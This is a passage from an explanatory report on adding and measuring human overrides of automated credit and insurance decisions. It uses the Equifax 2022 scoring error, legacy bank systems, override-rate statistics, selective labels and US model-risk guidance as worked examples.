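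EIOPA's opinion is addressed to national supervisors and creates no new rules, as DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) points out. A driver who thinks her premium is wrong can't use the opinion to demand a new price, but her national supervisor can ask the insurer which people can correct the price and what records it keeps. EIOPA also said it planned more detailed work on particular AI systems, which could make the opinion's expectations more specific.

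### Should underwriters have more discretion?

The case for discretion is that a rating class reflects only the average risk of its members. Two drivers can have the same age, address and record even though one has just stopped driving to work at night. If the rating plan doesn't account for that change, the software will charge them the same price. An underwriter who could consider it might set a fairer price, just as loan officers sometimes improve on a model when they have information it lacks.

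Discretion over prices is also suspect under US insurance law because rates must not be unfairly discriminatory. This generally means that customers with the same expected costs should pay the same price. If two identical drivers each pay $1,168 and one gets $100 off because she complained persuasively, the price difference does not reflect risk. The insurer would also have to recover the $100 from its other customers.

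An underwriter's judgment about one driver is also difficult to check. Suppose drivers in a class have a 5% chance of making a claim each year, and the underwriter gives one a discount because they believe that driver's chance is only 4%. An average driver in the class has about a 77% chance of going five years without a claim, compared with about 82% for the safer one. Five years without a claim would therefore be very weak evidence that the discount was justified. In lending, a bank at least learns fairly soon when a borrower stops paying.

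For ordinary car and home insurance, the case against open-ended discretion seems stronger. The insurer can get most of the benefit of discretion by turning good individual reasons into filed rules. If several customers show that they have stopped commuting, the insurer could file a discount for anyone who proves the same with an employer's letter or mileage readings. It would also need to tell all its customers about the discount, which would otherwise still mostly help those who complain.

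Underwriter discretion makes more sense for a chemical plant or a concert tour, because there may be few similar risks to group into a class. The underwriter should still record the facts behind a price so that a colleague could apply the same reasoning to the next plant.

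## Adding override to a system already in use

The reversal process described earlier needs a history of every decision and a way to send corrections to the systems that acted on that decision. An old system may have neither, because its designers never expected a person to change its decisions.

Automation may also have removed the people who used to change decisions. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, explains that front-line staff traditionally follow management's rules and use discretion where the rules are unclear or don't cover a case. When software takes over their work, the firm loses that discretion. A bank that adds override later has to fit it into a process that no longer has a place for human discretion.

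### Why old systems resist overrides

In the earlier example of the customer whose overdraft limit fell from $2,000 to $500, suppose the bank's software is 15 years old and stores the limit in a single field. Each change overwrites the previous value, so no record remains that the limit was ever $2,000. The bank may not have kept the inputs or the model version either, and without them it can't reproduce the decision. Caetano and colleagues point out that auditors are used to asking people why they made a decision, which doesn't work with software that doesn't record the reasons for its decisions.

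The bank may not know what else reads that field. The card system probably does, and a marketing job or a spreadsheet in the collections department might too. Some of these pick up changes only overnight. If an analyst restores the limit at 11:00, the card system might not receive the change until the next day, and a job that recalculates limits could undo it first.

A model from an outside vendor may not let staff override its decisions. Staff sometimes get around this by changing an input, for example by raising a customer's income until the software approves her. She gets the right result, but the bank now holds a false income figure, and the override won't appear in any count of overrides.

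Other workarounds are harmless until someone needs to correct a decision. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026) describes a bank employee reading a balance from a decades-old terminal and typing it into a newer web form. If the balance is corrected in the old system, the correction won't reach the form unless she types it in again.

Performance targets can also conflict with override. Suppose a manager has to keep 95% of 10,000 monthly loan applications fully automatic, which allows 500 referrals. If the bank now wants analysts to see 12% of applications, or 1,200, the manager will miss the target by complying. The bank should change the target before it trains any reviewers, perhaps by setting a separate one for how quickly analysts decide referred cases.

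### Equifax's 2022 score error

A mistake at Equifax shows how hard it is to redo decisions that other firms have already made. Lenders had to do much of the work that human overrides would require, although the case involved none.

On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. The CFPB found that the company had put test code into live use. Some scoring models then calculated date-based values from a fixed date instead of the current one. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores*, citing an industry source, gives the age of a person's oldest account as an example of such a value.

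Equifax began investigating on 22 March and fixed the fault partly on 6 April and fully on 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement in which Equifax denied wrongdoing. According to the company's own analysis, cited by the CFPB, more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax said its initial analysis indicated that only a small number of people might have received a different credit decision.

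Fixing the code did not change decisions that lenders had already made. On 1 June, nearly eight weeks after the fix, Fannie Mae's *Selling Notice* (2022) reminded lenders of their duty to correct wrong credit data. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from US lenders, had only recently learned of the problem. HousingWire quotes a Freddie Mac letter warning that the faulty data could also have reached lenders through resellers, so a lender could have used it without dealing with Equifax directly.

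Equifax estimated that a fault might have affected about 12% of its credit reports from 17 March to 6 April (Freddie Mac, 2022). A bank that handled 10,000 applications a month and bought every report from Equifax would have received about 7,000 reports in those three weeks, of which about 840 might have been wrong. To find out which decisions to change, the bank would need each corrected score, the applicant's other details and the rules in force on the day of the decision.

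Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022), a letter to lenders dated 24 June, kept the work manageable by not requiring lenders to reassess the affected loans or buy them back because of this error alone. Instead, Fannie Mae based its price adjustments on the corrected scores. For loans that had gone through its automated underwriting software, it would send lenders a list of changes and give them 45 days to object. For other loans it had already bought, lenders had to submit the corrected scores by 31 March 2023, almost a year after Equifax fixed the code.

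This was a reasonable way to deal with mortgages that lenders had already made, but it did nothing for people they had refused, who had no loan to reprice. Equifax told people to contact the lender if they thought the error had affected an application, but many applicants would have had no reason to suspect their score. Two years later, the Pennsylvania Attorney General still urged lenders and insurers to review what they had sold in March and April 2022 (*Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*). Equifax agreed to continue reimbursing them for corrections if they applied by the end of 2024.

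Repairing data can take much longer than repairing code, even within one firm. The CFPB also describes a second Equifax bug from March 2022, which duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. Equifax fixed the code on 12 April but was still removing the duplicates in November. During the cleanup, it found another 10,000 duplicates, created since January 2020.

### Three designs

A bank can add override to an old system in three main ways.

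| Design | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer in front of the old system | New software catches each decision before other systems receive it, and substitutes a reviewer's decision if there is one | The old system needs little or no change | Programs that use the old database directly bypass it |
| Separate manual path | A reviewer fills in a form, and staff change each system by hand | The bank can start within days | Staff can miss a system, and the old software can undo their work |
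| Rebuilt decision service | New software replaces the old and treats human decisions as normal | It can keep a full record and enforce one set of rules | It takes longest and can change decisions by accident |

The layer uses a technique that *Event Interception* (Cartwright, Horn and Lewis, 2024) recommends for replacing old software one part at a time. The technique intercepts updates to the old system and sends some of them to a new component, because the old system is often difficult or costly to change. In the overdraft example, the layer would replace the old software's nightly $500 with the analyst's $2,000.

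German bank staff who take unusual applications out of the automated process are already using a manual path, which may be enough for a small bank. Suppose reversing a decision by hand takes an hour longer than reversing it through an override layer, staff time costs $40 an hour, and one in ten manual reversals goes wrong and costs $300 to repair. With 40 reversals a month, the manual path costs an extra $2,800 a month. If the layer costs $100,000 to build and $2,000 a month to run, it saves $800 a month and takes more than ten years to pay for itself. With 400 reversals a month, it pays for itself in four months.

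The bank can also use the designs in sequence. It can start by handling overrides by hand, add a layer when volumes grow, then replace the old software behind the layer and eventually discard the layer. *Strangler Fig*, an article on replacing software gradually, defends such temporary code because it reduces the risk of each change and lets the business benefit sooner.

### The order of work

Whichever design the bank chooses, it should find out where decisions go before it lets anyone change them.

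| Step | What it produces | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Trace every consumer | A map of who uses each decision, when they receive it and how to correct it | A test change turns up somewhere that isn't on the map |
| Build a decision record beside the old system | A lasting copy of each decision, with its inputs and model version | The record and the old system have different totals for the day |
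| Review in shadow | An estimate of how many decisions people would change, and why | Reviewers often lack the documents they need, or disagree about the same file |
| Open one product and one effect | The first real reversals | A restored limit drops again overnight |
| Reconcile every day | A list of mismatches, each with someone responsible for it | The same mismatch keeps coming back |
| Widen, and keep a way back | More products and effects | Staff need to repair more reversals by hand after each addition |

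### Finding every consumer

Engineers can search the code and the job schedule for the overdraft field, and log every program that reads it. They need to keep logging for longer than a month, because a 30-day log has only about a one-in-three chance of catching a quarterly job. Logs also don't record what happens after someone copies the figure into a spreadsheet, so the bank has to ask the staff who use it.

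Two separate searches can give a rough idea of how many consumers are still missing. Suppose the logs reveal 20 and interviews reveal 15, with 12 on both lists. The bank has found 23 different consumers. If the searches were independent, the likely total is:

20 × 15 / 12 = 25

So about two are probably still missing. The true number may be higher, because a consumer that is hard to find by one method is often hard to find by the other.

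The bank can then change the limit on a dummy account and see where the new figure appears over the next few days. Each entry on the map should name an owner who has agreed to accept corrections. For an outside company, the entry should also state whether the contract requires the company to accept them.

### A record beside the old system

The decision record should copy each decision when the old software makes it. If a limit fell to $500 at noon and rose to $1,000 at four, a nightly copy would miss the drop. The old field can keep holding the current value for programs that need it, while the new record keeps the history.

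The CFPB's order against Equifax is a useful guide for such a record. It requires a single record for each dispute, with everything the customer and the lender submitted, every change to the file, and the outcome. Equifax must keep most of this for three years and be able to search and export it in bulk.

The record should start with what the bank knows. If nobody can tell which model version made last year's decisions, the bank should mark the field "unknown", since a guess could end up in a letter to a customer or a regulator. If a vendor's model doesn't report its version, the bank can run the same 50 invented applications through it every morning. An unexpected change in the results suggests the vendor has changed something.

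### Shadow review

In a shadow review, analysts examine real cases and record what they would have changed, but the software's decisions stand. This lets the bank estimate the workload of human review before customers depend on it.

Suppose the software cuts 1,000 overdraft limits a month, and analysts review a random sample of 400 cuts. They would have reversed 24, or 6%. The 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 9%, so the bank should prepare for roughly 40 to 90 reversals a month if it reviews every cut. At 20 minutes each, reviewing the sample takes 133 hours. Having two analysts review some of the same files is also useful, because frequent disagreement suggests that the rules for overriding are unclear.

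The analysts should note which systems they would have needed to correct and which documents were missing. If they couldn't find a payslip in 150 of the 400 files, the bank should add a way to request payslips from customers before adding a button for restoring limits.

Shadow decisions may differ from real ones. An analyst risks nothing by disagreeing with the software in a trial, and may be more cautious when she is responsible for a real decision. During a shadow review, she also normally can't phone the customer, so she may miss facts that would have changed her mind. A shadow review doesn't legally count as human involvement, because the analyst has no power over the decision. If she finds an obvious mistake, the bank should correct it by hand straight away, even though this complicates the trial.

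### The first live overrides

The first product to get override should have enough cases to reveal faults, and mistakes should be cheap. Restoring an overdraft limit meets both conditions better than approving a loan, because the bank can lower the limit again but can't simply take back a loan it has paid out. With 40 reversals a month, each restoring $1,500 of credit, the bank puts at most $60,000 at risk in the first month.

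The number of reversals matters because faults may be rare. If a fault spoils 5% of reversals, a bank that makes 40 has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 23% for a bank that makes five.

At this stage, the new software should change only the limit. Staff can continue to refund fees by hand, using a checklist from the consumer map. The bank then knows where to look if something goes wrong, and a faulty message can't trigger hundreds of refunds.

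Every morning, after the overnight jobs finish, someone compares the decision record with the systems that hold a copy of the limit. They have to check both ways. If a recorded override has no effect in the old system, a job has probably undone it. If a limit has changed with no matching decision in the record, staff may still be using an old workaround.

Suppose 60 overrides are in force and three of the limits have fallen back to $500. The bank discovers that a weekly job bypasses the layer and writes to the database. If nobody can safely change that job, the layer can restore the limits as soon as the job ends. But if the job lowers them at 02:10 and the layer restores them at 06:00, a customer's payment could still be refused at 05:00. The bank should either close that gap or leave those customers on a manual path until it can.

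### Widening, and keeping a way back

Even if all 40 reversals in the first month work, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. After 120 reversals without a failure, the upper limit falls to about 2.5%. The bank might therefore wait three months before it automates fee refunds, which are harder to recover if they go wrong, and longer before it adds loans.

A rollback should stop new overrides without cancelling existing ones. If the bank just switched off the override layer, the old software would cut the limits of every customer an analyst had helped. A safer rollback keeps those limits protected, sends new cases to the manual path and notifies reviewers of the change. The bank should test it on dummy accounts before it is needed.

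Adding override means changing live decision software, which can cause the kind of error override is meant to correct. Equifax's settlement with Pennsylvania requires the company to review changes likely to harm credit scores before they go live, and to train developers to keep test and live systems apart. If Equifax could have restored its earlier code on 22 March, when it started investigating, the scoring error would have lasted five days instead of about three weeks.

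### What AI coding changes

AI has made it much cheaper to rewrite old software. In 2026 GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot coding agent, moving it from the programming language TypeScript to Rust. Engineer's Codex (2026) reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* that the new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. AI charges came to around $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the project, spent roughly three working weeks on it. Toub estimated that the same work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

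GitHub also moved one component at a time, shipping 135 releases during the migration, so it never had to switch everything over at once. Colleagues reviewed the work, but no person read all 800,000 lines (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*), so the project depended heavily on automated tests.

*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, a blog post about a Microsoft job advertisement, calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines in months. GitHub's project makes that objection seem too strong when the hard part is writing the code. It still applies to banks, because a team rewriting a program has to know what the program is supposed to do.

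24matins' *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that nearly 40% of banks worldwide still rely on COBOL, an old programming language that fewer and fewer developers can maintain. OpenAI, which sells AI models, says such models have become better at understanding and converting COBOL, though the work still needs expert supervision.

Engineer's Codex explains that AI is well suited to rewriting software because the old program serves as a specification, but warns that AI agents tend to miss the old program's hidden behaviour. For example, a bank's software might never cut the limit on accounts with code 7, because the collections department once used that code for customers in hardship. If nobody wrote the rule down, a new version could omit it and cut those customers' limits the first night it runs.

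The bank can look for such differences by running the old and new versions on the same cases. If they disagree on 0.2% of 10,000 decisions, analysts have only 20 to examine. But a month's test won't reveal a rule that applies only at the end of the tax year. The test also uses the old system's answers as the standard, so a disagreement may turn out to be an old mistake that the bank should fix.

The choice between the three designs changes when code is cheaper to write. If AI cuts the cost of the layer in the earlier example to $10,000, and its running cost to $500 a month, the small bank with 40 reversals would recover its money in less than five months instead of more than ten years. Banks that could never have afforded to rebuild their decision service could also realistically do so. AI can also help trace a field by searching millions of lines of code for every program that uses it.

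Adding override later can't recover information the bank didn't keep. The CFPB found that Equifax sometimes deleted disputed items without leaving any record of them, so it couldn't check whether they came back. A bank that has overwritten its old limits has the same problem, and may have to rely on customers' letters and statements to work out what it decided.

Outside firms also have to cooperate. A vendor may refuse to reveal its model version or accept a reviewer's decision, and a company that receives the bank's data may have no duty to correct it. The bank usually has the most influence when it renews the contract, so it should have its demands ready by then. If the vendor's contract has three years to run, the bank may need an override layer on top of the vendor's system, even if it could write a replacement in a month.

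The bank also needs enough reviewers, however quickly it writes the software. Having a person check all 1,000 limit cuts each month would take more than two full-time analysts, and the bank also needs someone to deal with the mismatches every morning. If the software is ready in March but the new analysts can't start until June, the bank should wait until June to offer customers a review.

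## Measuring overrides and learning from them

Once reviewers can override the software, the bank has to find out whether their decisions are better than the software's. The bank can count overrides every month, but it may take two years to learn whether an approval was right, and it usually never learns whether a decline was right.

### The two override rates

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a bank in a month. Of the 2,000 who score below the cut-off, analysts approve 120, so the low-side override rate is 6%. Of the 8,000 who score at or above it, analysts decline 400, so the high-side rate is 5%. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin for national banks, defines the rates this way. If the bank divided the 120 approvals by all 10,000 applicants, it would report 1.2%, and that figure would fall whenever more people with high scores applied, even if the analysts hadn't changed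 what they do.

A referral band makes the low-side rate harder to define. Suppose the cut-off is 200, the band runs from 190 to 209, and 700 applicants fall inside it. Analysts approve 100 of the 300 who are below the cut-off and 300 of the 400 who are at or above it. They approve only 20 of the 1,700 applicants who score below 190.

| How the bank treats the band | Low-side overrides | Applicants | Rate |
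|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 20 | 1,700 | 1.2% |
| Splits it at the cut-off | 120 | 2,000 | 6.0% |
| Counts all of it as below the cut-off | 420 | 2,400 | 17.5% |

The OCC considered it inappropriate to leave the band out, because decisions on marginal applicants help show how well the scorecard works. It recommended using the top of the band as the cut-off, which gives the 17.5%. That seems harsh on analysts who agreed with a score of 205, so a bank might do better to report the band on its own line. The bank has to use the same method every year to compare one year with the next.

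### Whether the approved customers repay

Suppose 12 of the 120 low-side approvals (10%) default. If a repaid loan earns the bank $400 and a default costs it $4,600, the bank breaks even at a default rate of 8%. The analysts therefore seem to have lost the bank about $100 a loan.

But 120 loans are too few to be sure, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 15%. At 5% the bank would make $150 a loan, and at 15% it would lose $350. To narrow the interval to two points either side of 10%, the bank would need about 860 overrides, or seven months' worth. It would also have to wait, since the OCC notes that a borrower's quality may not become apparent for 18 to 24 months. By then the bank may have replaced the model. Missed payments in the first six months give an earlier but rougher indication.

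The bank should also compare the default rate on an officer's overrides with the rate expected among all applicants with similar scores. Compliance Action (1999), a US compliance publication, instead advised lenders to check whether their bad loans included a disproportionate number that the scoring system had denied. It called such a result "concrete evidence that the system works (and the loan officer doesn't)". That test is too hard on the officer, because people with low scores should default more often than other customers, even if the officer picks the best of them. If 20% of all applicants with those scores would have defaulted, an officer whose picks default at 10% has halved the risk. The loans still lose money, so the bank should ask for stronger evidence before it approves one, but the losses don't show that the officer can't judge borrowers.

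The difficulty is that the bank doesn't know the 20% figure, because it declined the other 1,880 people.

### What declined applicants can't show

The 400 high-side declines are even harder to judge because none of these people got a loan, so we can't observe whether they would have repaid. This problem, known as selective labels, affects the model as well as the analysts.

Lenders can lack repayment data for a very large share of applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses LendingClub's records for 2012, when the company issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications. About 16% of the loans defaulted. LendingClub required a credit score of at least 660, so none of the 180,903 applications below that score, nearly half the total, led to a loan. The records therefore can't show how those applicants would have repaid.

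The German lender Kreditech has better evidence, because it once gave loans to 1,967 people without scoring them. According to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), their default rate was 1.7 times that of customers accepted in the usual way. Kreditech normally accepted about 69% of applicants, so if the 1,967 were typical, those it would have rejected defaulted at a little over three times the rate of those it would have accepted. The scorecard was therefore useful, but the default rate of accepted customers alone would badly understate the risk of all applicants.

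Lenders often try to fill the gap by estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved, a method called reject inference. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues found in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) that reject inference has only modest potential to improve a scorecard. They got more from correcting how lenders evaluate a scorecard to account for rejected applicants.

Statistical corrections need two conditions that overrides tend to break. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on both when it compares algorithms with people. First, applicants with the same recorded facts must be equally likely to repay, whether or not they got a loan. An analyst who approves only applicants with a convincing employer's letter breaks this condition, unless the bank records what the letter said. Second, every kind of applicant must have some chance of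 approval, which isn't true below a strict minimum score.

If the bank assigns files to analysts at random, it can estimate how often marginal applicants default by comparing strict analysts with lenient ones. Suppose two analysts each see 2,000 similar applicants. The strict one approves 1,860, of whom 74 default, and the lenient one approves 1,940, of whom 90 default. The 80 extra approvals come with 16 extra defaults, which suggests that 20% of these marginal applicants default. But chance alone could easily produce a difference of 16, so the bank would need far more files.

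### Approving some applicants at random

The most reliable way to learn about declined applicants is to lend to a few of them, chosen at random. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, describes an experiment at a South African microlender with 787 applicants who had failed the normal criteria. A loan officer had first removed anyone who was egregiously uncreditworthy. J-PAL, a poverty research centre, reports that the loans to these marginal applicants were profitable, though much less so than ordinary loans. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes a lender near Manila whose credit-scoring system picked out marginal applicants and gave each a preset chance of approval.

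The bank in the example could do the same with its 400 high-side declines. Suppose it excludes 150 people because an analyst found signs of fraud, a lost job or payments they clearly couldn't afford, then approves one in ten of the other 250, or 25 a month. If 15% of them default, the bank loses an average of $350 a loan. After ten months it has made 250 such loans at a cost of $87,500, and the confidence interval for the default rate runs from about 11% to 20%. The whole interval is above the 8% break-even rate, so the bank has good evidence that its analysts were right to decline these people.

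If only 5% default, the bank earns $150 a loan and learns that it has been missing about $37,500 in profit a month. Neither result applies to the 150 people it excluded.

The main ethical objection is that the bank lends to people it expects to have trouble repaying, partly for its own benefit. A borrower who defaults may face debt collectors and a damaged credit record. J-PAL found that the South African loans increased borrowers' perceived stress, although symptoms of depression fell among men. Those were small, short-term, high-interest loans, so the effects of a $12,000 bank loan could be quite different.

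On the other hand, the applicants asked for the loan, and without a test the bank may go on refusing good borrowers for years. A lottery seems defensible if it covers only people whose ability to repay is in doubt, and if the bank limits the damage when a borrower can't repay. For example, it could lend $2,000 instead of $12,000 and waive late fees. Smaller loans are a weaker test, however, because someone who can repay $2,000 may not be able to repay $12,000.

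The lottery should happen after the analyst records her decision. Otherwise she might decide less carefully, or steer a favourite applicant into it. Defaults on loans approved by the lottery should also stay off her record, since she declined those applicants.

### Why the rate alone proves little

A low override rate may mean that the model is good. It may also mean that analysts accept its decisions without checking them, that the override form takes too long, or that staff change an applicant's recorded income to get the result they want. A high rate may come from a poor model, overconfident analysts or a referral band that sends them only difficult cases.

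Even two teams with the same rate can be doing very different work. Suppose each reviews 1,000 cases and makes 78 overrides:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 120 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 30 | 72 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 48 | 6 |
| Overrides that were right | 38% | 92% |

Both teams catch 60% of the model's errors. Team A makes more mistakes than it corrects, so the bank would do better without it. To tell the teams apart, the bank needs repayment data or test cases with known errors.

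Published evidence on overrides is mixed. Sargeant and colleagues cite research in which most lenders' overrides were either no better than random or systematically favoured already advantaged groups. The field studies described earlier found that overrides can help when officers have information the model lacks. A bank can't assume that its own analysts resemble the people in either set of studies.

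The direction of overrides can be more informative than their number. US bank supervisors noted in their 2011 guidance on models (FDIC 2024 version) that staff are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. An analyst with a target for approvals has a reason to question declines and leave doubtful approvals alone. If her low-side rate rises at the end of each month while her high-side rate falls, the target is probably affecting her decisions.

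### US guidance on overrides, 1997 to 2026

For nearly thirty years, US supervisors treated frequent overrides as a warning sign. In the 1997 bulletin, the OCC listed "excessive overrides" among the problems its examiners had found, and said that too many overrides defeat the purpose of a scoring model. It set no numerical limit, but told banks to choose their own maximum rates, track every override by reason, and phase out any kind they couldn't show to be effective. The OCC accepted that a reasonable rate depends on the product and how the bank uses the model.

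Lenders came to believe in a limit anyway. In December 1999, a reader asked Compliance Action whether examiners looked for discrimination when a lender overrode more than 10% of scores. Compliance Action replied that this was "more or less right", at least at the OCC, but was only "the word on the street" and not in the written procedures. It suggested that lenders set their own audit trigger at an override rate of 5% or less, and look for patterns by branch and loan officer. The evidence for the 10% rule is therefore hearsay. The rule would also have been a crude test, since the bank in the example would pass or fail depending on how it counted its referral band.

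The 2011 guidance took a better approach because it covered the results of overrides as well as their number. It told banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track how they performed. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, was often a sign that the model needed revision.

On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with the revised guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the 1997 bulletin. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* does not contain the word "override", and Orrick lists override analysis among the detailed topics that the agencies dropped.

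In the remaining text, the agencies encourage banks to listen to the people who use a model and to compare its output with actual outcomes. They also say that such comparisons help to evaluate expert judgment, but they mean judgment that is part of a model's design, not an analyst's decision on one applicant.

The guidance isn't enforceable, so a bank won't face supervisory criticism just for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover generative or agentic AI.

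The OCC partly filled that gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, which covers "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI, in areas such as credit decisions and fraud detection. According to a footnote, the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems (OCC, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that examiners may consider how reversible a decision is, and whether a bank monitors rare but harmful failures as well as average performance. But the framework creates no new expectations for banks, so a US bank that tracks its overrides in late 2026 does so mainly to manage its own losses and legal risks.

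### Measuring disruption

Even good overrides can cause delays and leave systems out of step with one another. Five measures cover most of this:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Time to decision | Days from complete application to final decision, for the typical case and the slowest 10% |
| Queue age | Days that each open case has waited so far |
| Failed reconciliations | Share of reversals where at least one system doesn't match the decision record the next morning |
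| Reversals reversed again | Share of reversals that change again within 90 days, with the cause |
| Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 decisions, separately for reviewed and automatic ones |

The bank needs both time measures because each can hide a problem. Suppose analysts get 100 cases, close 90 of them in two days and put off the 10 hardest for three weeks. The average time to decision would still be two days, because it includes only closed cases. Queue age would show that 10 customers had been waiting for three weeks.

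A reversal may change again because something failed or for a good reason. Suppose 4 of a month's 40 reversals change again within 90 days. In two cases, a nightly job undid the analyst's decision, so engineers have a fault to fix. In another, a second analyst read the same contract differently, which suggests an unclear rule. In the last, the customer lost her job, and the bank was right to look again. Reporting only the 10% rate would not help anyone decide what to do.

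The number of complaints is the weakest of the five measures. It may fall because customers are happier, or because the phone line is so slow that people give up. It may also rise after an improvement, such as when the bank starts telling customers how to ask for a review.

These figures don't show whether human review is worth the delay. Where the law allows fully automated decisions, the bank could let the software decide a random tenth of the cases in the referral band and compare their waiting times, complaints and defaults with the rest. Anyone who asked for a review would still get one. The comparison can't cover applicants whom both the software and the analysts would decline, but it is much fairer than comparing the referral band with the easier cases outside it.

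### When overrides enter the training data

Banks retrain their models on recent cases, which include the ones that analysts changed. This can make a model worse in two ways.

A model trained to predict analysts' decisions will copy their prejudices along with their knowledge. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests a more careful approach, which learns from experts' decisions where the experts consistently agree. In simulations it did better than the alternatives, except in its known failure case, when experts share the same bias. If every analyst distrusts applicants who work in restaurants, for example, the model will learn to rate those applicants as riskier.

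If the bank trains on repayment instead, the training data may leave out the cases the model got wrong. Suppose 100 people who work in a failing industry score above the cut-off. Analysts phone their employers and decline the 60 whose jobs look least secure. Of the 40 who get loans, 2 default. The new model therefore estimates a default rate of only 5% for people in this industry and gives them higher scores. If the bank then stops using the analysts because it thinks they are no longer needed, it will lend to all 100, and perhaps 26 will default.

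Low-side overrides cause a similar error. The bank approved people whose income had halved only if an employer confirmed that they would return to work. If the training data include the lower income but not the employer's confirmation, the model may rate people with halved incomes as fairly safe and start approving those who have no job to return to.

Repeated retraining can make the error larger. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which a model accepts only one type of person, all of whom succeed. Each retraining on those people alone moves the model towards its most extreme possible setting, because the data include no one whose outcome might contradict it.

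### Keeping recommendation, override and outcome apart

To avoid these errors, the bank should store what the model recommended, what the analyst decided and what happened afterwards as separate facts. A single field labelled "good customer" or "bad customer" would mix them up. Three cases might look like this:

| Field | Woman on parental leave | Man whose employer closed | Applicant chosen by lot |
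|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 194 | 230 | 212 |
| Recommendation | Decline | Approve | Approve |
| Analyst's decision | Approve | Decline | Decline |
| New fact | Confirmed return to full pay | Employer closed | None, analyst's judgment |
| Chance in the lottery | Not entered | Excluded | 10% |
| Final action | Loan made | No loan | Loan made |
| Outcome | Repaying after 24 months | Unknown | Defaulted in month 14 |

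An unknown outcome has to be recorded as unknown. If a program fills the blank with "no default", the man whose employer closed will count as a customer who repaid. The lottery odds also matter because the bank can use them to estimate how all eligible applicants would have behaved. Since one in ten got a loan, the bank can count each borrower as ten applicants.

The new fact should have its own field so that the next model can use it. The bank also needs to keep some of the randomly approved loans out of the training data and use them to test the new model before it goes live.

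### What to change when a pattern appears

A pattern of overrides may call for a change to the model, the policy or the reviewers' work, depending on its cause.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Several analysts approve people because of the same verified fact, and most repay | The model lacks the fact | Ask for it on the application form and add it to the model |
| Analysts reach different answers on the same evidence | The policy is unclear | Write a rule for that evidence |
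| One analyst overrides far more than colleagues with similar files | Personal judgment, or pressure from a manager | Check a sample of her files, then her training and targets |
| Overrides jump after a software release | Faulty code or data | Fix the fault and reopen the decisions it affected |
| Low-side approvals keep losing money | Analysts accept weak evidence | Narrow the permitted reasons |

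Sometimes the bank only needs to move the cut-off. In an example from the OCC's 1997 bulletin, a score of 200 once meant 60 good accounts for every bad one, and later meant only 30. If the odds have halved at every score, the model still ranks people correctly, so a higher cut-off restores the old level of risk. Asking analysts to correct for the change case by case would be slower and less consistent. If the odds at high and low scores have moved closer together, the model is getting worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones, and the bank may need to replace it.

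The bank should be careful about blaming an analyst for a high override rate, which may be due to chance. Suppose six analysts each review 200 similar files, and the team approves 6% of them against the model's advice. One analyst approves 20, or 10%. Even if all six work the same way, there is about a one-in-ten chance that at least one of them will reach 20. The bank should read some of her files, but it shouldn't take away her authority to override the model on this evidence alone.

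After a change, the overrides that prompted it should become less common. For example, a bank might add confirmed returns to work to its model because analysts were making 45 overrides a month for that reason. If they are still making 40 a month three months later, the model probably isn't using the information properly.
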